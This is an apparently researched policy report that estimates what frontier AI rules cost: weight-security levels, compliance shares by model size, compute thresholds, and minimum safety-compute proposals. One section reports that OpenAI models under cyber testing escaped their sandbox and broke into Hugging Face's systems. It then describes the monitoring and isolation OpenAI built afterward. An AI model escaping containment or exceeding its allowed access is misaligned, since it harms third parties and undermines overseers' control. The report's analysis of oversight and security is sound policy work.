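The weights of a frontier model, the numbers that training adjusts, take up terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that the weights combine everything that went into the model, including computing, training data and improvements in method. A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect because more employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

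Someone who stole GPT-4 in 2023 would have avoided its whole development cost of $140 million to $190 million, not only the cost of the final training run. The thief would not have gained OpenAI's customers or the knowledge needed to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers that knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation, so a company that protects only its weights can still lose its technical lead.

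Theft also endangers the public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the best of its time, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

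### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

The SL5 requirements in the table come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers. The requirements address an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

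| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Access for few people, through software that makes copying difficult; continual test attacks, some by an elite outside team |
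| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, security audits of the code in all hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded equipment, a two-person rule in secure areas, chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer |

Defence is expensive partly because it has to be broad. Strong protection against one kind of attack does nothing against the others, and some attacks are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

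The cost of staying at a security level can also rise over time. RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker it should stop, so a company needs stronger defences as those attackers improve. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network at a median cost of $168. If criminal groups get models like that, the measures RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop them.

### Buildings, staff and slower research

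The first two levels are cheap for a company with a frontier budget. RAND notes that organisations get much of SL1 just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and advises them to buy existing security products instead of inventing their own. SL2 mostly means applying good industry practice everywhere, though it also requires qualified security staff available at all times.

At SL3, staff become a substantial recurring cost. A hypothetical team of 100 security specialists would cost $60 million a year, as much as an evaluation institute of the same size. The outside team that attacks the company's defences would cost extra, and RAND says it should have "substantial funding".

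At the highest security level, construction is the largest cost. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions in funding". It proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners. The estimate covers entire facilities, so it gives little indication of how much the security alone would add. For example, if a secure data centre cost $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power cost $25 billion, security would add $5 billion.

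Developers cannot reach SL5 quickly, however much they spend. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do that, developers would have to start on the buildings and hardware now, because chipmakers take years to develop new security features and current commercial chips fall short. Nevo envisions a national effort of two to three years, beginning with small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. A developer that waited for a legal requirement before starting could therefore be unable to comply for years.

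Contractors also find it hard to quote firm prices while the specifications are unfinished. The July 2026 workshop agenda of the US standards agency, NIST, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's draft for SL5 (NIST, 2026). NIST has since published its own draft guidance for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

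Lost productivity is the least visible cost. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice the theft. A megabyte is still enough for more than 150,000 words of ordinary answers every second. But the limit interferes with training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their draft and suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying the updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

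The SL5 draft would also stop researchers from running any code next to the weights until someone had tested and signed it. If such rules made Anthropic's research 5% less productive, the loss would be worth almost $1 billion a year at its 2026 rate of spending, sixteen times the cost of the 100 security specialists. The 5% is invented, and good design could reduce the loss. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, and the draft lets many experiments run in a less restricted part of the secure network.

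Responding to alarms also reduces the computing time available. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this loss complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. A $5 billion cluster loses about $4 million in value a day under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation method, so shutting it down for a day to investigate a false alarm would waste roughly that much.

### One percent of a cluster

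A measure that adds 1% to the price of a $5 billion cluster costs $50 million. That is more than sixty times the highest estimate for the proposed federal reports, Wan's $815,500 a year. It is also more than four times the earlier illustrative total of $11.3 million for a large testing team, an outside audit and documentation.

The difference is partly because the $50 million is a one-off cost, while the reports recur every year. If the security equipment loses value as fast as the chips, the first year's share is about $14 million. This is still about seventeen times Wan's figure, but only 0.07% of Anthropic's yearly research and development spending.

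If security added about 14% to the price of this one cluster, it would cost 1% of that budget in the first year. For a company securing ten such clusters, adding 1.4% to the price of each would cost the same share. Developers that rent their computing would pay for security through higher rents instead of construction costs.

### Who would pay without a law

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so the law causes little of their spending on basic security. A company should be willing to pay for a measure up to the loss it expects the measure to prevent:

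*yearly value to the company = reduction in the yearly chance of theft × the company's loss from a theft*

Suppose a measure cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 1% a year, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion. The measure is worth $40 million a year to the company. If a theft would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure is worth another $400 million a year to the public. If the measure costs $100 million a year, a company acting in its own interest would reject it, although society would gain from it. The whole $100 million a year would therefore be attributable to a law that required the measure.

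Nevo gives this kind of harm to outsiders as one of two reasons companies underinvest in security. The other is competition, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not, unless the same law binds those rivals too. Security can also bring in revenue. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware protection for weights could let developers deploy models in highly sensitive national security settings where current protections are inadequate.

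Existing laws largely let developers decide how much security to provide. The three state laws prescribe no security level, and signatories of the EU Code choose which attackers to defend against. Promising protection against foreign governments commits a developer to much higher costs than promising protection against criminals. Because the three state laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, companies have a reason to promise only the security they already provide.

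Developers' public security commitments have been modest. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had since promised security that could withstand criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitments.

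In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its safety and security practices fit the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. If so, the security rules add little to its costs, though they may add more for companies with weaker security practices. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

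### Containing models during training and tests

Developers also have to secure the environments in which they train and test models, because a capable model may break out of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. That August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

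OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the resulting system in November. The company now trains frontier models without internet access, puts risky work behind several layers of isolation, monitors the models' behavior and can stop them quickly from a central point. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on these measures, does not give their cost.

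OpenAI estimated in its August post that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce outputs, which also happens during reinforcement learning and testing. The percentage varies a lot between types of work. Simple detectors check everything the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing.

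The 20% overhead applies to only part of OpenAI's computing budget, but the cost could still be very large. If 5% of the roughly $50 billion of computing that OpenAI committed to for 2026 were monitored inference, monitoring would cost $500 million a year, or 1% of the total. The 5% is an assumption, but even a tenth of that amount would equal the cost of the $50 million security measure in the cluster example, and monitoring is a recurring cost. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

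Staff costs are small by comparison. OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams to the most serious warnings and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person from each team on duty around the clock would take about fifteen employees and cost about $9 million a year at $600,000 each. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would replace some of these salaries with computing costs.

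OpenAI attributed the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that its Astra model might have reached the highest cyber risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. It did not attribute them to a law. But it plans to add the new safeguards to that framework, so this voluntary spending could become a legal obligation in California, even though legislators did not specify it.

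## How the burden changes with model size and developer size

OpenAI can pay for its monitoring out of a computing budget of about $50 billion. Unless the law exempts it, a start-up that trains one model a year would have to write the same kind of framework and hire the same kind of auditor with less than a thousandth of that budget.

### Fixed and variable costs

Some compliance costs are the same for every model, and others grow with the computing that goes into it. If development cost is roughly proportional to training compute, the compliance share is:

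*share = (F + vC) ÷ (kC) = F ÷ (kC) + v ÷ k*

Suppose a developer pays a fixed compliance cost F, plus v for each unit of training compute, and development costs k per unit. For a model trained with C units, compliance cost as a share of development cost is F ÷ (kC) + v ÷ k. The first term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so the share falls with model size but never drops below v ÷ k.

In The Future Society's table, compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold when investment rises 33-fold. A straight line through the smallest and largest models gives a fixed compliance cost F of about €818,000 and a variable cost v of about €6,000 per 10^24 FLOP. Chips, networking and energy cost about €19 million per 10^24 FLOP. With these values, the compliance share is 4.3% for the smallest model and 0.07% for the largest, and it approaches a floor of 0.03% as models grow. The published figure for the smallest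 model is only 1.34% because The Future Society also included the same €41 million staff cost for every model. The formula leaves out such fixed development costs, so it exaggerates the burden on a small developer that spends most of its money on people.

Frameworks, audits and incident reporting are mostly fixed costs, so they take a smaller share of a larger budget. The round-the-clock reporting roster priced earlier at $1.1 million a year would take 1.1% of a $100 million research budget, but 0.006% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it checks, so its cost grows with the company. Security measures that add a percentage to the price of a cluster also cost more as a developer grows. If a law required such monitoring or security measures, even the largest developer would have to spend a minimum share of its budget on them.

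### Cheaper computing under a fixed threshold

Frontier models keep getting larger, so fixed compliance costs take up a shrinking share of their budgets. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so the cheapest model above a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations costs less to train every year. Legal and audit fees are not falling in the same way, so compliance takes up a growing share of that model's budget.

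At GPT-4's cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP came to about $19 million. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million, which implies $7 million for 10^25. The 2026 figures below assume that the same computing gets about 28% cheaper each year, as implied by Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. The compliance costs come from The Future Society and are in dollars.

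| Training run | Computing cost | Compliance cost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, mid-2024 | $7 million | $1.06 million | 15% |
| 10^25 FLOP, mid-2026 | $3.7 million | $1.06 million | 29% |
| 10^26 FLOP, mid-2024 | $70 million | $1.53 million | 2.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP, mid-2026 | $37 million | $1.53 million | 4.1% |

The 2026 costs are projections and may be too low. Computing power was expensive to get at short notice that year, and a start-up that rents at cloud prices might pay about twice what an owner does. A 10^25 FLOP training run could therefore cost the start-up from $4 million to $14 million.

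Comparing compliance costs with the final run alone also makes the burden look larger than comparing them with the whole development budget does. Suppose a start-up trains one 10^25 model a year, spends four times the cost of that run on research computing in total, and employs 30 researchers at $330,000 each. Its development budget is about $25 million, and the $1.06 million compliance cost is about 4% of it. That is a noticeable expense, though an investor willing to risk $25 million on a model would probably not withdraw over it. But a testing team ten times larger, like the one in the earlier $11.3 million illustration, would take nearly half the budget.

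Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper would keep such companies outside the rules, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a projection of training costs by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Most of this comes from better algorithms, which halve the computing needed every eight to nine months. On that trend, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what took 6 to 8 × 10^25 two years earlier, which is more than the largest model of 2024 used. A start-up near the EU threshold may therefore be far behind today's frontier and still have a model that lawmakers would have considered frontier when they wrote the Act.

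### How many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that global AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives cumulative totals, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

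| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | – | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Early evidence fits the forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted 24 by the end of 2024, so developers added about six in the first three and a half months of 2025. That pace is about 21 a year, close to the median forecast of 22. The forecast for the largest models may be too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (December 2026) puts leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP. If each leading developer has trained one, the total is already near the top of the forecast range.

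These totals don't show how many companies are regulated. They include models that developers offer only in China, older models that the EU duties may not reach, and image or video generators that may not count as general-purpose. One company can also have several models. But the totals leave out companies that modify somebody else's model, and the underlying database misses some less prominent models.

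Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. If regulators covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest existing model's training compute, the median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would be covered each year through 2028. With the frontier near 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would now be about 10^26, the same as in the three US states. A moving threshold keeps the burden away from small developers, but it works only if a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when another developer trains a larger one.

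### Size tests and rules for modified models

SB 1047's second test, a training cost above $100 million, would have offset falling compute prices. At the projected 2026 price, $100 million buys about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the effective compute threshold would have risen almost threefold.

SB 53 instead bases most of its duties on the developer's revenue. A start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from those duties however large its model is, and because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot avoid them by moving its training into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to resources in this industry, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing is also exempt. AB 1's test of research spending would close that gap because it does not depend on sales. Any such test makes costs jump at the threshold, but the jump under SB 53 is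 modest. Even the $11.3 million programme would be 2.3% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million.

The EU reduces the work for smaller firms but does not exempt them. Under the AI Act's preamble, small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law generally have fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million, should have simpler ways to comply. This lowers F in the formula. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold, but a start-up planning a training run can't be very sure of either outcome.

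Most start-ups adapt existing models rather than train their own from scratch, so the rules for modifiers matter more to them than the headline threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a systemic-risk model as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. At the projected 2026 price, that much compute would cost about $120 million for a 10^27 FLOP model and about $1.2 million for a 10^25 FLOP model. A company adapting a smaller model is therefore more likely to become a provider than one adapting a larger one.

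The final text of SB 1047 had a separate test for modifiers, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. SB 53 instead protects them by requiring that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the law's computing threshold, so a company that spends $50,000 fine-tuning a frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

### What counts towards compute and cost

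What counts toward a compute threshold can matter as much as moving the threshold by a factor of ten. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a count that included every experiment could be close to ten times as high as one that included only the final runs.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a broad count that includes all the computing a developer uses on the way to the final system, even on branches it later discards, but excludes wages and hardware purchases. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, prefers to count only end-to-end training, without repeated computations or abandoned branches. The broad count is harder to game, but it brings in smaller developers. For example, a start-up whose final run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the EU threshold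 if its experiments used another 8 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues worry most about the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, distils it into a smaller one, and reports only the computing for the smaller model. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the computing for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to make V3. The Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would count the teacher's computing, while the Forum's recommendations would not. The loophole is less useful in California, because training a teacher above 10^26 FLOP already makes a company a frontier developer, whichever model it releases.

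Companies could also stay below the threshold by dividing the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a partner then trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The model's total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, although neither company has used that much itself. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. They would generally exclude the compute used to train free, openly available models, since anyone can build on those, but would let regulators count it if the same developer had published the model in about the previous six months. Two companies with an informal understanding could still stay below the threshold.

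Under the proposal, exceeding either a compute threshold or a cost threshold would trigger the duties. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the compute threshold by replacing computer-generated training data, which is cheap but uses a lot of computing, with data written by people, which is expensive but uses none. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both thresholds. This gave small developers more protection, but it also let a developer avoid the duties by staying below either threshold. No accounting rule can fully protect small developers and also fully prevent avoidance.

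Safety work needs its own exception. If training a model to refuse criminal requests counted towards the total, a developer just below a threshold could avoid an audit by skipping that training. Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, provided the developer can justify the claim to an auditor. Developers often describe capability research as safety research, so the auditor would have to check these justifications. Developers would need to keep itemised accounts for this, which is another fixed cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts could add to the regulatory burden and expose sensitive information.

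### Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold

The dispute over small developers resumed in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, which said some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he argued on 30 November that established laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

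The second argument follows from the formula, and Anthropic has accepted the principle too. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend. The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, many of them from the same few companies, while most start-ups build on models that others have trained. But Sacks did write "eventually", and the 10^25 run would cost about $1 million by 2030 if prices kept falling at the same rate. By then, a bill whose only test was a fixed compute threshold would cover many ordinary companies.

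Anthropic's public reply mostly addressed critics who thought its draft bill was too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement by Anthony Cimino, who heads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino defended the draft as a translation of Anthropic's policy proposals for a few congressional offices, and promised to change the parts that would override state law. He also said it was probably time to reconsider how much harm a risk must threaten before the rules apply, a threshold the draft had copied from California. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates feared the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

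Congress already had a bill that addresses Sacks's complaint. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, sets different requirements for developers of different sizes. Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A bill can protect small companies without being weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the FRONTIER Act much stronger than Anthropic's draft. AB 1 uses the same 10^25 threshold that Sacks attacked, but it also has a spending test, and the start-up with a $25 million budget would fall well below it.

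### Open-weight developers

Developers that publish their models' weights face a different problem, which has little to do with size. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the model, add a filter or monitor how anyone uses it. A company that serves its model from its own computers can discover a problem after release and fix it the same day.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do more of its safety work before release. It needs to test what the model can do without its safeguards, because someone will remove them. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the developer can only make the model safer or withhold the weights, because the EU Code's option of recalling the model would not work after release. The extra testing adds to F, and the developer may have less revenue to pay for it because other companies can sell access to the same model.

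A duty to control every copy of a model would amount to a ban on publishing weights. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 feared that its shutdown requirement would have this effect, and the final text limited the requirement to models and copies under the developer's control. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. But under any of the state laws, a developer that promised in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model could not keep that promise for weights it had already published.

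Open release also removes some costs, because the developer no longer has to protect the published weights from theft or monitor how others use the model on their own machines. Strong security could cost far more than testing and paperwork, so an open-weight developer could spend less overall on safety obligations than a closed developer of the same size. However, the public still bears the risk that the security was meant to reduce.

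## How much computing power goes to safety, and proposals for a minimum share

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them sets a minimum amount of safety research, so a developer can comply with all three and still do very little. The low cost of complying is therefore not evidence that developers spend enough on safety.

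Some researchers and legislators now want to require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. Devoting one more percentage point of its computing power to safety would cost a leading developer hundreds of times more than its safety paperwork does.

### Pledges and targets

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what people intend. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20%, according to people familiar with it.

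The pledge would have become easier to keep each year, because it applied to the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by mid-2023, and the company's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026. The true shares could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

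A target that applies to current budgets does not shrink in this way. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third would be about $6.5 billion a year at its 2026 rate of spending. But "ethical use" could include work that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

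More recent promises do not include numbers. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord reserves no computing for safety research.

### What developers disclose

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If all the computing that did not serve paying customers went to research, 6% would be worth about $780 million a year at the company's spending rate in the first half of 2026. That is about seventy times the earlier illustrative total of $11.3 million for a large testing team, an outside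 audit and documentation.

The estimate covers one company for one week and relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels. The share could be very different in a week with a large training run than in a week without one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable figures, and no leading developer seems to report regularly what share of its research staff works on safety.

Safety's share of computing can also understate the effort spent on it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training. If safety staff made up 16% of all researchers and each used a third as much computing as a colleague working on capabilities, they would use only 6% of the computing.

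Safety work includes monitoring as well as research. Anthropic, for example, has a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about 0.002%. A developer that counts such monitoring as safety will report spending a larger share of its computing power on safety than one that counts only research.

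Outsiders have tried to estimate how much of their resources AI companies devote to safety by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) set out to test the common belief that Anthropic devotes the largest share, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with several Chinese developers last. Publication counts probably overstate the share of companies' work that goes to safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and to publicise safety research.

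To improve public data, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing. The company plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor such figures. But Gan judges that developers do not yet keep the records an audit would need, so those records would have to improve first.

### Where safety research ends

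Even with better records, it would still be unclear what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do harm and makes it a better product. A tool for finding out why a model failed can help researchers fix a dangerous tendency or raise a benchmark score.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that regulators could apply. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. But they rejected the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, because a strict limit would then leave companies no computing power for safety research. Their definition exempts narrow categories of safety and product work, and mostly leaves out activities that need little computing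 power.

Larsen and Dean (2026) apply a similarly strict rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, some of Anthropic's 6% would probably count as capability research.

When a company uses far more computing for capability research than for safety research, mislabelling a small part of the capability research can greatly inflate the reported safety share. Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical disclosure in which 64% of a company's computing goes to capability research and 4% to research that barely affects capabilities. If the company moved a tenth of the first category into the second, it would report about 10% for the second, more than double the true figure.

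Auditors could catch some of this. In a longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they did not count as capability research. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, the error could exceed the entire safety share of a company that reported 5%.

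### From disclosure to spending floors

The most detailed proposal for a minimum share is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. One of its four options would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The aim is to slow the development of more capable models as well as to increase safety work.

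The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would raise it towards 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research. Anthropic would be close to the starting level. Its 6% was a share of research computing, which would be about 4.4% of all computing if research took 73%. Anthropic would need more than four times as much safety computing to reach 25%.

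The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the computing they count towards the minimum, so that no one has to judge what counts as safety. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies would keep their newest methods out of any experiment they had to publish, so the research might apply less well to their best models. Auditors could therefore approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing to non-profit safety researchers.

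A minimum share measures only how much computing power a company uses for safety. A company could meet it by running large experiments that reveal little, and it would get no credit for safety work that depends more on skilled researchers than on computing power.

Any such rule also needs reliable accounts of all the company's computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could otherwise obey the rule on the computers that auditors see and break it on others. Lifland therefore wants verified disclosure first and limits later.

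### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill includes both disclosure requirements and limits. Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

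The bill would also cap some research computing and let the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, require that a minimum share go to risk mitigation. Before setting a minimum, the agency would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap as a limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the agency would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, without naming them, and that the cost of the independent evaluation was undecided.

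The cost of a cap could vary greatly depending on which research it covers. The closest published figure for self-improvement is Anthropic's estimate that research led by AI took about 12% of its research and development computing in July. A cap on that category alone would initially leave most of the company's research untouched. Data Governance Signal describes a broader cap, on computing used to build more capable systems, which could include nearly all the research that Anthropic did not label as safety.

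"Risk mitigation" needs a definition too. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, describes the minimum as spending on safety and security. If security and monitoring count, developers could meet part of the requirement with computing they already use. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, filters that check for misuse use 4% of computing, so including them would raise the safety share from 4% to 8%.

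Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. Another OpenAI employee, who writes under the name Roon, likes other parts of the bill but worries about capping research as a fraction of a company's computing. Such a cap allows more research computing whenever the company buys more chips. If a company's computing doubled every six months, 15% of its computing a year from now would equal 60% of what it has today.

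SB 27 is still a proposal. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

### What five points of computing cost

Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing and a law makes it move five percentage points of that to safety:

*$20 billion × 5% = $1 billion a year*

This is about 1,200 times the highest estimate for the proposed federal reports, Wan's $815,500 a year, and almost 90 times the $11.3 million programme of testing, auditing and documentation. The sum would be larger at the leading companies. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing reached a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so five percentage points would cost it about $2 billion. OpenAI's computing budget for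 2026 is about $50 billion, so five points would cost it $2.5 billion.

Monthly reports would add little to this cost. A company that needed 20 specialists at $600,000 each to log and classify its computing would spend $12 million a year on them, or 0.06% of the $20 billion.

Moving five percentage points of computing power to safety takes the same fraction of a $20 million computing budget as of a $20 billion one, whereas the costs of frameworks and audits are mostly fixed.

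The table shows how much safety computing each target would require at the $20 billion company, assuming that 55% of its computing, or $11 billion, goes to capability and safety research combined. The amounts are totals that include the safety computing the company already does.

| Target | What the percentage applies to | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, three years on | 20% of the computing from three years earlier, with computing tripling every year | $0.15 billion |
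| Anthropic's share in July 2026 | 6% of research computing | $0.66 billion |
| Proposed starting minimum | 5% of all computing | $1 billion |
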